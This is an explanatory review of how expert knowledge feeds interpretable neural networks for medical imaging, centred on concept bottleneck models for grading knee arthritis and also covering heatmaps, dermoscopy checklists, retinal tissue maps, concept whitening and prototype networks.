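# Expert Knowledge in Interpretable Neural Networks for Medical Imaging

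## What an expert is asked to supply to an interpretable network

A neural network for medical imaging takes the pixels of a scan or photograph and returns a diagnosis, a grade of severity or a probability of disease. Its developers train it on a large set of images labelled with the correct answers, using a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs closely match those answers. The procedure does not require these numbers to mean anything to a doctor, and they usually do not.

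That opacity causes practical problems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes researchers who discovered that their network's output depended on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which reflected the type of equipment and nothing about the patient. Even a correct output can give doctors too little information to act on. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which describes a mammography system from Duke University, notes that doctors recommend a biopsy for every breast lesion with more than a 2% chance of malignancy. A radiologist told only that a lesion is "benign" has little reason to depart from that policy.

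### Heatmaps and models that people can read

In post-hoc explanation, a network is trained as usual and a separate method then explains its predictions. For images, the explanation is typically a heatmap (also called a saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the pixels that most influenced the output. The alternative is to build the network so that a person can read the steps leading to a prediction from the model itself. Such a network is called interpretable by design, intrinsically interpretable or ante-hoc.

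Rudin argues that every post-hoc explanation departs from the original model somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Even an accurate heatmap shows only where in the image the evidence lies, not what the network computes from it. In Rudin's example of a dog photograph, the heatmap supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". Barnett and colleagues point out that highlighting a vase reasonably explains why a picture counts as containing one, but not why the vase's pattern is Roman and not Asian. Many medical questions resemble the one about the pattern, because the radiologist can already see the lump and wants to know what about it suggests cancer.

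Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, tested three common heatmap methods on a chest X-ray classifier. LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, while Grad-CAM traces the output back through the network's layers. A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored the results for 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, on a scale from 0 to 3. Most heatmaps scored 0, meaning they had no clinical relevance, and many highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. The evidence is limited because only one radiologist scored a small sample, and the paper proposes a rival method. A heatmap that highlights areas outside the lungs might also be accurate if the classifier relies on those areas, and the radiologist's scores cannot distinguish a faulty heatmap from a faulty classifier.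 But the three methods' heatmaps overlapped little even for the same classifier, so at least some of the fault probably lies in the heatmaps.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a network loses when it is made interpretable. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, though with more confidence for tabular data than for images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, holds that fully interpretable models commonly lose accuracy and that full interpretability is often impractical for images. The survey covers a compromise called the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts a set of named findings from the image and then predicts the outcome from those findings alone. A reader can see that a CBM detected a bone spur and how much the spur counted towards the grade, but the part that detects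 the spur from pixels is usually still a deep network as opaque as any other.

### Concepts, and who provides them

The named findings are concepts, meaning properties of an image that a person can name and check. On a knee X-ray, one concept is the osteophyte, or bone spur, a bony projection along the joint margin. On a magnified photograph of a skin lesion, a concept might be a blue-white veil, which *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* describes as blue blotches under a white haze, without defined structure. On a mammogram, it might be a spiculated margin, where lines radiate from the edge of a mass. Doctors treat a spiculated margin as suspicious and a sharply circumscribed one as a benign sign.

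Building a network around concepts like these can draw on three kinds of expert knowledge, which are easy to confuse because the same specialist often supplies all three.

The vocabulary is the list of findings the model may use, with their definitions. For mammograms, much of it comes from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, which changes between versions. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) reports that the latest version dropped "microlobulated" from the list of mass margins because it overlapped with "lobulated", a term for shape. Developers also drop terms themselves. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) starts with 1,136 masses from Duke and excludes 41 with microlobulated margins, because there were too few to learn from, and 579 with obscured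 margins, because obscured margins are a poor guide to malignancy. This leaves 516 masses with three margin types.

Labels record which findings each image shows. In the Duke data, a fellowship-trained breast radiologist labelled the shape and margin of the masses, while microscopic examination of tissue determined whether they were cancerous. Pathology can therefore be used to correct a radiologist's judgement of malignancy, but a margin label can only be checked against another reader's judgement. The knee data that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used in *Concept Bottleneck Models* depend more on radiologists' judgement, since radiologists assessed both the individual findings and the overall grade of arthritis.

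Rules state how the findings bear on the diagnosis, and their precision varies widely. The Kellgren-Lawrence scale for knee arthritis, as reproduced in *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis*, assigns grade 2 to "definite" osteophytes with "possible" narrowing of the joint space, and grade 4 to large osteophytes with "marked" narrowing and other changes, so someone still has to decide what counts as marked. An expert may also supply no rule, and in most CBMs the network learns from the training data how much weight to give each finding.

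Knab and colleagues draw a related distinction between concept semantics and concept grounding. Semantics is the choice of which concepts the model should use and what they mean, which produces the vocabulary. Grounding connects each concept to patterns in the image, which produces a learned mapping from images to concept values. A network usually learns that mapping from labels, so an expert who labels images contributes to grounding but does not perform it. The order can also be reversed, with an algorithm finding recurring patterns first and a person or a language model naming them later. Rules are part of neither semantics nor grounding. They belong to the last part of the network, which turns concept values into an output.

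Like models that are interpretable by design, some post-hoc methods need a vocabulary, because they search a trained network for traces of concepts that people have specified. Koh and colleagues observe that these methods can fail when the network never learned the concept. A CBM avoids this by training on concept labels from the start, which is why it requires much more from experts.

### One skin lesion, three contributions

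Dermatologists inspect pigmented lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. To help spot melanoma, they can use the seven-point checklist of 1998, in which the vocabulary, labels and rule are unusually distinct.

The seven-point checklist consists of three major criteria (atypical network, blue-whitish veil and atypical vascular pattern) and four minor ones (irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and regression structures), as listed in *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019). According to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021), these criteria were chosen because they were frequently associated with melanoma in a set of 342 lesions (117 melanomas and 225 atypical moles). Each criterion needs a definition before anyone can apply it. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines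 an atypical network as one whose lines vary more than usual in colour, thickness and spacing, with an asymmetrical distribution and some grey.

Suppose a lesion shows an atypical network and irregular dots but none of the other five features on the list. A dermatologist looks at the photograph and labels it with seven entries, two "present" and five "absent". In *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, 106 dermatologists with more than five years' experience of dermoscopy each marked 11 features as present or absent in 30 cases, without knowing the biopsy results.

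The rule is arithmetic:

total score = 2 × (number of major criteria present) + 1 × (number of minor criteria present)

According to Kato and colleagues, a score of 3 or more makes a lesion suspicious enough to justify removing it. The invented lesion scores 2 for the network and 1 for the dots, so it just meets the threshold. Had the dermatologist overlooked the dots, the lesion would have scored 2 and passed as harmless. No single finding scores 3, so a lesion always needs more than one to reach the threshold. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* goes further than Kato and colleagues and treats a score of 3 as melanoma, not just as grounds for removal.

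A network needs the vocabulary to define what it predicts, and labels on many images to learn to predict it. The scoring rule is optional, because developers can build in the checklist's points or let the network fit its own weights to biopsy results.

*Bulk Production Augmentation Towards Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) cites a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 76.2% for 40 experts using the checklist, so they missed one melanoma in four and flagged nearly one in four of the lesions that were not melanoma. Experts miss some melanomas because they overlook the checklist's findings and others because the findings are absent, and these figures do not separate the two. Kato and colleagues note that nodular melanomas, a subtype, often lack the well-known criteria. Better labels would help a network with the overlooked findings, but not with melanomas that lack them.

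### Measuring models and readers

Two measures recur in this literature. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. Reader agreement is how often experts give the same image the same label, and researchers usually correct it for chance and report it as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

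Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Radiographic evaluation of osteoarthritis of the hip*, two observers gave the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade to 50 of 61 hips (82%), yet kappa was only 0.55. One observer placed 44 hips in grade 0 and the other placed 50, and two people assigning grades at random in the same proportions would agree about 60% of the time. The observers' agreement exceeded chance by about 22 percentage points out of a possible 40, and kappa is the ratio of the two.

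Researchers also use kappa to compare a model with a human reader. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system that grades knees from separately measured findings, graded osteophytes at four sites around the joint, with 75 test images per site. The mean kappa against the manual labels was 0.38, and the mean AUC was 0.66. Both are modest, and a kappa this low can reflect a weak model, inconsistent labels or both.

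### The argument for a limit

The following concern about designs that depend on expert concepts combines points raised by Rudin, Barnett, Rafferty, Knab and their co-authors.

1. A model that reaches its diagnosis through named findings needs someone to name them. Rudin makes the general point that it takes domain expertise to construct both the features a model uses and the definition of interpretability for a given field.
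2. In specialist fields, only experts can name the findings and recognise them reliably. Barnett and colleagues describe aspects of mammograms so subtle that an untrained eye has difficulty picking out even the important ones.
3. Expert time is scarce, and experts disagree. Rafferty and colleagues call a fully annotated training set in medical imaging "infeasible and expensive", and Barnett and colleagues cite relatively low agreement among radiologists on difficult readings.
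4. The experts' list may not cover what the task needs. Knab and colleagues write that developers rarely know the complete set of relevant concepts in advance, and a CBM has no legitimate route for information that no concept carries.

Therefore the requirement for expert concepts limits where such models can be used.

Premises 1 and 2 establish that interpretable networks depend on experts, and premises 3 and 4 describe different limits that result. If the limit comes from premise 3, it affects diseases and hospitals for which nobody can obtain enough consistent labels, and more money or better use of experts' time could reduce it. If it comes from premise 4, it affects diagnoses that depend on something no specialist has named yet, and more labelling with the same vocabulary would not reduce it.

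## How a concept bottleneck model is built: grading knee X-rays

The modern CBM dates from 2020, when Koh and colleagues published their knee model, but the idea is older. In 2009, researchers built systems that recognised faces and animals from attributes that people had named. Networks trained to go straight from image to answer soon became more accurate than those systems. Koh and colleagues found a simple way to turn an ordinary modern network into a CBM, and tested it on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds in photographs.

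### From X-ray to grade

An ordinary image network passes the pixels through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, until the last layer gives the answer. To build a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize one layer so that it holds exactly k numbers, one for each concept. During training they add a penalty whenever the number in a concept's slot differs from the expert's label for that concept. The layers up to this point form the concept predictor, g, and the layers after it form the diagnosis head, f. For an X-ray x, the predicted grade is

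ŷ = f(g(x))

In the knee model, g is a ResNet-18, a widely used image network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The researchers retrained its last 12 convolutional layers on knee X-rays and added a layer that outputs ten concept values. The head f is a small three-layer network that turns those ten values into a grade without access to the image.

Experts label concepts only in the images used to develop the model. For a new patient, the model predicts the findings itself.

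A three-layer head is harder to interpret than a weighted sum. A user can change one concept value and see how the grade changes, but cannot look up how many points a bone spur adds to the grade. Knab and colleagues report that most later CBMs use a linear head, where each concept has a fixed weight.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example has an image xᵢ, concept labels cᵢ (cᵢⱼ is the label for the jth concept) and a grade yᵢ. Squared error measures the knee model's mistakes on both concepts and grades.

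Independent training fits the two parts separately:

choose g to minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ (gⱼ(xᵢ) − cᵢⱼ)²

choose f to minimise Σᵢ (f(cᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The head learns from the radiologists' labels here, although in use it will receive predictions from g, which contain errors.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f to its output:

choose f to minimise Σᵢ (f(g(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)²

This lets the head adapt to the concept predictor's errors. For example, if g consistently underestimates joint space narrowing, f can compensate by giving narrowing more weight.

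Joint training fits both parts at once:

choose f and g to minimise Σᵢ [ (f(g(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ (gⱼ(xᵢ) − cᵢⱼ)² ]

The weight λ sets how much concept error counts relative to grade error during training. Suppose moving the narrowing value away from its label would lower the squared grade error by 0.05 and raise the squared concept error by 0.02. With λ = 1 the total falls by 0.03, so training tends to make the move, but with λ = 5 the total rises by 0.05, so training tends to avoid it. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network, while a very large λ amounts to sequential training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which reuses the same knee data, describes a larger λ as enforcing the experts' concepts more strongly.

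Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one that gave the most accurate final predictions while concept accuracy stayed high. They chose 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. A low λ can cause leakage, where a value labelled "narrowing" also carries other information about the grade.

### One knee and one correction

The knee in this example is hypothetical. Suppose the model scores each finding from 0 to 3, the scale used in the Osteoarthritis Research Society International atlas. *Relation between phalangeal bone mineral density and radiographic knee osteoarthritis* describes 0 on this scale as normal and 3 as most severe. Suppose also that the head is linear, to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and that it predicts the original Kellgren-Lawrence grade from 0 to 4.

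The concept predictor finds moderate bone spurs on the inner (medial) side of the joint but almost no narrowing. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray judges the narrowing to be definite and changes its value from 0.5 to 2.

| Finding | Weight | Predicted value | Points | Value after correction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medial joint space narrowing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Medial tibial osteophyte | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
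| Medial femoral osteophyte | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Seven other findings | various | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | 0.1 | | 0.1 |
| Predicted grade | | | 1.8 | | 2.7 |

The knee's grade, rounded to a whole number, rises from 2 to 3. This matches the scale in *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis*, which defines grade 3 as moderate osteophytes with definite narrowing and some sclerosis (hardened bone). Replacing a concept value and recomputing the output is called a test-time intervention. It needs no retraining because only f has to run again.

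The radiologist can use the same operation to explore hypothetical questions. If she decides that the tibial spur is an artefact of the image and sets its value to 0, the grade falls from 2.7 to 1.9. This shows how the model's prediction would change, not how the disease would change if the knee itself were different. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value could then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the disease.

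In the basic design, correcting one finding leaves the other findings unchanged. A knee with definite narrowing may well have some sclerosis too, but the sclerosis values in the example stay at 0 until someone edits them. Knab and colleagues describe later methods that update related concepts automatically. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) recodes the same ten knee findings as 40 yes-or-no concepts and studies which ones to ask a person about.

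### What the radiologists had recorded

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used X-rays from the first visit and four yearly follow-ups. Each observation was one knee at one visit, and there were 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. They used 21,340 observations for training, 3,709 for validation (choosing settings such as λ) and 11,320 for testing, and kept each patient within a single group.

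Besides the overall grade, the study recorded 18 findings by location:

- osteophytes, sclerosis and bone cysts, each at four sites (the inner and outer sides of the femur and tibia)
- joint space narrowing, on the inner and outer sides of the joint
- chondrocalcinosis (calcium deposits in cartilage), on each side
- attrition (worn bone) of the tibia, on each side

The model uses only ten of these findings. Koh and colleagues dropped any finding that was absent from at least 95% of the training images, which removed all the cyst, chondrocalcinosis and attrition findings. A dropped finding could still have appeared in as many as 1,067 training images, but the researchers found that this was too few to predict it accurately, and that including the rare findings made the predicted grades worse. The model therefore cannot record these findings, such as a large cyst, even though radiologists had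 named them and looked for them.

Radiologists checked some of the ten remaining findings more carefully than others. Two radiologists graded each knee overall, and a third stepped in if they disagreed about whether the grade was below 2 or about the direction of change between visits. Two radiologists also read joint space narrowing, with a similar procedure for some disagreements. A single radiologist read the other findings, which make up eight of the model's ten concepts.

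Most knees with little or no disease received no reading for these eight concepts. Apart from narrowing, the study assessed individual findings only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered 0. A 0 can therefore mean either that a radiologist looked and found nothing or that nobody looked. Knab and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in many CBMs, where zero can mean weak evidence, definite absence or missing information.

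Grade 0 means no narrowing or bony reaction, while grade 1 means doubtful narrowing and possibly a slight bony lip. Most knees in both grades had the same filled-in zeros for osteophytes, so the concept values did not distinguish the grades. Koh and colleagues therefore merged the two grades and moved the others down by one, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

The merger also removed the difficult distinction between grades 0 and 1 from the test. *Knee-xRAI* kept all five grades, and its more accurate model recognised only 42% of grade 1 knees, placing 35% in grade 0 and 21% in grade 2. Results on the merged scale are therefore not directly comparable with those of systems that separate grades 0 and 1.

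### How accurately the model graded knees

Koh and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Grade error is in units of the merged scale, so an RMSE of 0.4 is two-fifths of a grade. They had rescaled the concepts to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting a concept's average would give an error of about 1. For comparison, they trained a standard network on grades alone and a multitask network that predicted both the grade and the findings, without making the grade depend on the findings.

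| Network | Grade error (RMSE) | Concept error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680, using a probe |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | not reported |

The joint and sequential CBMs beat the standard network by 0.023 of a grade. This difference is larger than the variation between repeated training runs but too small to matter much to a patient. The bottleneck did not make grading worse, which is the more useful result.

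The CBMs also had an advantage over the standard network because they learned from ten concept labels per image in addition to the grade. The multitask network had the same extra labels but no bottleneck, and its error of 0.425 differs from the CBM error of 0.418 by no more than the variation between runs. Most of the small gain therefore probably comes from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

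Knee grading also suits a CBM because the ten concepts describe the findings that largely define the Kellgren-Lawrence grades. Koh and colleagues suggest using CBMs for tasks defined by standard concepts. By contrast, pathology determines whether a breast mass is cancerous, and no list of visible findings is guaranteed to be enough to predict the result. On the bird task, which had 200 species, the standard network was more accurate, misclassifying 17.5% of photographs against 19.9% for the joint CBM and about 24% for the other two CBMs.

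Even for knees, grading from findings alone can be much less accurate than grading that also uses the image directly. *Knee-xRAI* tested one version that uses 50 measurements of narrowing, osteophytes and sclerosis alone, and another that adds a direct path from the image. Agreement with the reference grades, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.63 for the measurements alone and 0.84 with the direct path. The paper attributes the gap to a limited summary of the findings, not to interpretability itself.

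The number of concept labels is a plausible reason for the difference. Orthopaedic specialists had labelled the findings in only 400–500 images for *Knee-xRAI*, and its osteophyte grades agreed poorly with manual ones. Networks can grade these findings much better. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (2019), which describes itself as the first large-scale experiment of its kind, reports kappas of 0.79–0.86 for osteophytes and 0.91–0.94 for narrowing. The systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of label numbers. A direct path from the image recovers accuracy but weakens test-time intervention, because it may carry the same information as the concept the user has just corrected.

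CBMs can also need fewer images. The sequential CBM matched the standard network with about 25% of the data, or roughly 5,300 training observations. It used more labels, however, because each observation came with ten concept values and a grade. That makes about 59,000 labels, against about 21,000 grades for the standard network trained on all the data. Koh and colleagues argue that this trade-off can still be worthwhile in medicine, because obtaining new images may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor who is already reading an image can add labels at lower cost.

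Finally, the researchers used the bird photographs to test whether concepts protect a model from misleading cues, such as the word "portable" on an X-ray. They pasted each species onto one type of background for training and changed the pairing for testing. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint CBM misidentified 48.2%. Because each attribute belongs to several species, it appeared against several backgrounds, so the background was a poorer guide to the attribute than to the species. Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts might not protect the model.

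### What happened when concepts were corrected

To test interventions at scale, Koh and colleagues replaced the human with an oracle, a program that substitutes the recorded label for the model's prediction. It corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had most improved grading on the validation images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

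How much corrections helped depended on the training scheme. The independent CBM was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate with all ten concepts corrected. Its head had been trained on recorded labels, which are also what the oracle supplies. In a joint CBM with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, because its concept values had drifted from their labels and the head was no longer suited to the true ones. A linear head gained less from corrections than the three-layer head, though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. The researchers could not explain this difference.

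These results probably overstate what a person could achieve. The oracle always enters the recorded label, which a second radiologist would sometimes disagree with. Some zeros were also recorded only because the patient never reached grade 2, so entering one gives the head information about the grade that a radiologist could not get by looking for a bone spur. Narrowing does not have this problem, since the study assessed it in everyone. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would require studies with people.

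*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such studies with 705 members of the public. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told apart two species of sparrow. Some participants worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could edit those concepts. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten.

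On the emails, participants were 76% accurate alone, 81% with the answer and 83% with the concepts, whether or not they could edit them. The differences among the three assisted groups were not statistically significant. Concepts did help when the model was wrong. In those cases, participants who could see but not edit them were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that a CBM improves on an unexplained answer only when people find the task difficult, can identify the concepts easily and interact with the model. A radiologist who can recognise narrowing would meet the second condition, but may not find the grading difficult enough to benefit.

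### Whether a network learns the findings without being taught them

Koh and colleagues used linear probes to test whether a standard network learns the radiologists' findings on its own, which would make training it on concept labels unnecessary. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of a trained network, fitted to predict a concept label as closely as possible. They tried the outputs of several layers and reported the best result.

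The best probe had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the CBMs. The concepts have a standard deviation of about 1, so the squared error is roughly the share of variation left unexplained, which is 46% for the probe and 28% for the CBMs. The probe's average correlation with the recorded labels was 0.72. The paper gives the CBMs' correlation as 0.84 in one place and at least 0.87 in another, and 0.84 fits an error of 0.53 better.

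A network trained only on grades still contained about half of the information about the findings. This is expected because the grades depend on the findings, but it is not enough to recover them reliably. Probing a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own features under constraints meant to make them interpretable, also gave a concept error of 0.68, so the constraints did not bring its features closer to the concepts radiologists use.

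This supports using concept labels during training if a hospital wants the model to report those findings. It does not show that the labels must come from experts, because the probe and the CBM both learned from the same radiologists' labels and the experiment did not test a cheaper source. The standard network may still have contained the missing information, since a linear probe can recover only what a weighted sum of the network's numbers expresses. The standard network also graded knees almost as well as the CBMs, so the findings were needed more for explaining and correcting the grade than for predicting it.

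Even an accurate probe would not allow test-time intervention. It would show that the network contains information about narrowing, but not how to change that information without disturbing everything else, or whether the grade depends on it.

### Why good concepts can reduce the data a model needs

Koh and colleagues also analyse a simplified problem in which concept labels reduce error. The input X is a list of d normally distributed numbers. The concepts C are weighted sums of the input plus noise, and the target Y is a weighted sum of the concepts plus more noise:

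C = XB + ε₁

Y = Cb + ε₂

An independent bottleneck estimates the weights B from inputs and concepts, and the weights b from concepts and targets. A standard model skips the concepts and estimates d weights directly from inputs to targets. Both use least squares, the usual method for fitting a linear model. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n goes to infinity,

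(excess error of the bottleneck) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the number of concepts.
- d is the number of input values.
- σC² is the variance of ε₁, the part of each concept that the input does not determine.
- σY² is the variance of ε₂, the part of the target that the concepts do not determine.

The bound comes from the number of weights each model estimates and how noisy its targets are. The standard model estimates d weights from a target with both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σY² + σC²)/n. In the bottleneck, the step from input to concepts also has d weights per concept but only the concept noise, so it contributes about dσC²/n. The step from concepts to target has the target noise but only k weights, so it contributes at most about kσY²/n. The bound is the sum of these two contributions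 divided by the standard model's excess error.

Take k = 10, d = 1,000 and σY² = 1. If the concepts have little noise, with σC² = 0.1, the bound is

(0.01 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.10

so the bottleneck has at most about a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, with σC² = 1, the bound is

(0.01 × 1 + 1) / (1 + 1) ≈ 0.51

and at least half of the excess error may remain removable only by collecting more data. Making the concepts ten times noisier thus raises the bound from 0.10 to 0.51. Using ten times as many concepts, with σC² still at 0.1, would raise it only to 0.18.

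The result is asymptotic and linear, so it cannot predict the performance of the knee model. It requires far more training examples than input values, but each knee X-ray has 262,144 pixels and the training set has 21,340 observations. It also assumes that the input affects the target only through the concepts, and therefore that the experts' list is complete. σC² does not directly measure disagreement between radiologists, because noise in a concept also changes the target in these equations, whereas a radiologist's mistake changes the label but not the knee.

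### How CBMs have developed since 2020

The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two CBM papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images, while others apply the design to text, video, tables and time series. Early CBMs, like the knee model, generally needed training data in which people had already labelled every concept. Many recent ones get their list of concepts from a language model and detect them with a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images paired with text and can score how well a phrase fits an image. Researchers still use all three training schemes, and there are still few studies with real users.

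## Which interpretable designs need expert concepts and which do not

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes the CBM's two-stage structure as typical of concept-based networks. But not every interpretable design needs a specialist to label findings in thousands of images before training starts. Some reduce the expert work by using outlines of tissue or small collections of examples instead of labels on every image. Others learn their own features, which a person then has to interpret.

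### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system analyses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. OCT resembles ultrasound but uses near-infrared light, and it produces a stack of slices through the retina. One network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes of anatomy, disease or image artefact. A second network uses this tissue map to estimate the probabilities of several diagnoses and to recommend one of four referral levels, from "observation only" to "urgent".

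The vocabulary is the list of 15 classes, which the researchers chose to separate all the diagnoses relevant to referral. The labels are tissue outlines that ophthalmologists drew by hand in 877 training scans, and a senior colleague with more than ten years' experience reviewed and edited them. Outlining only about 3 of the 128 slices in each scan took roughly as much work as outlining 21 full scans, but covered far more patients and diseases.

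The 877 scans are far fewer than the more than 21,000 labelled knee observations that Koh and colleagues used, but an outline contains much more information than a yes-or-no label. The network works on slices of 448 × 512 pixels, so each marked slice provides about 229,000 pixel labels, although neighbouring pixels are largely redundant.

The second network learned from 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. The researchers obtained these diagnoses by searching clinical notes automatically and having trained ophthalmologists and optometrists review the scans. Experts also supplied a rule that assigns each diagnosis a level of urgency, and the referral follows the most urgent diagnosis the system detects. The network learned from the data how patterns of fluid and scar tissue relate to the diagnosis, so no expert had to specify this relationship.

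On 997 new patients, the system chose the wrong referral level in 5.5% of cases, while the two best of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scan. A single network trained to predict the referral directly from the scan also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the tissue map did not affect accuracy.

The map made it easier to adapt the system to scans from a different manufacturer's machine. On these scans, the original system made the wrong referral for 46.6% of patients because the first network incorrectly identified extra retinal layers in the unfamiliar-looking tissue. Ophthalmologists marked 527 slices from 152 scans from the new machine, and the researchers retrained the first network while leaving the second unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. The researchers didn't need a new set of diagnosed scans for training, because a pocket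 of fluid has the same diagnostic meaning whichever machine recorded it.

A clinician can compare the map with the scan and reject a referral based on a badly drawn outline. The step from map to diagnosis is harder to check because the second network is also a deep network. De Fauw and colleagues also note that each pixel can have only one label, so the map may lack information needed for other diagnoses.

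### Concepts supplied as collections of examples

Concept whitening also needs a vocabulary, but it does not need concept labels on the images used to train the network for diagnosis. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) observe in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that a layer of an ordinary network spreads information about any one concept across many of its numbers. They replace one standard layer with a module that rearranges those numbers so that each chosen concept has its own axis.

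If z is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image, the module returns

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ)

Subtracting the average μ centres the numbers on zero. Multiplying by W "whitens" them, which means that they become uncorrelated with one another and each has a variance of 1. Q then rotates the axes. Someone provides a set of example images for each concept, and the training procedure chooses the rotation that maximises

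Σⱼ (average value on axis j among the examples of concept j)

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, and the examples of bone spurs average (0.6, 0.8) after whitening. If we rotate the first axis to point in that direction, the examples average 1 on the first axis and 0 on the second. Training improves the network's predictions on the main images and, after every 20 batches, adjusts the rotation using the concept examples.

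The examples can come from a separate collection with no diagnostic labels. A hospital could in principle take examples of each finding from a teaching atlas, which would cost far less than labelling its own archive. But the atlas images may differ from the hospital's in irrelevant ways, such as the equipment used, and the axis may capture this difference along with the finding.

Chen and colleagues tested the module on photographs of places, using cropped pictures of everyday objects as concept examples. Adding it changed the accuracy of four standard networks by less than one percentage point, and a trained network needed only one more pass over the data. They also compared how similar the network's numbers were for images of different concepts with how similar they were for images of the same concept. The ratio of the first to the second averaged 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with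 the module, so the concepts became much easier to tell apart.

An axis named after a concept can respond to something cruder than that concept. When the researchers placed the module in an early layer, the images scoring highest for "airplane" mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The highest-scoring images consistently showed airplanes only when the module was in a later layer. A person has to look at the images to find out whether an axis matches its name.

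Medical findings pose a further difficulty because they tend to occur together, while whitening makes the axes uncorrelated. Suppose, in the simplest case, that each axis gives one number per image and that bone spurs and joint space narrowing have a correlation of 0.6. If one axis matches spurs exactly, the other can have a correlation of at most 0.8 with narrowing, because it must exclude the part of narrowing that is correlated with spurs.

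Concept whitening also explains less than a CBM does. The prediction can use all the axes in the layer, most of which have no name, and Chen and colleagues say that the method gives some insight into the network but does not fully explain its computations. Using the unnamed axes probably helps to preserve accuracy when the list of concepts is short, but a doctor who reads the named axes may see only a small part of what determined the diagnosis.

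### Prototypes that matched healthy tissue

Prototype networks explain a prediction by showing similar examples. The 2019 design ProtoPNet divides an image into patches and compares each with a set of prototypes, which are patches from training images. It might classify a photograph as a particular bird species because one patch resembles the wing in a training image of that species. The developers supply only the class of each training image, and the network learns the prototypes. A user can compare the matching patches without anyone having to name the feature they share.

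Barnett and colleagues first applied ProtoPNet unchanged to mammograms, to classify the margins of breast masses as circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated. Some of its prototypes for "spiculated" contained healthy tissue, and the network used similarity to healthy tissue to decide whether a margin was spiculated. Its accuracy on validation images was still high, and it appeared to be learning medically relevant features.

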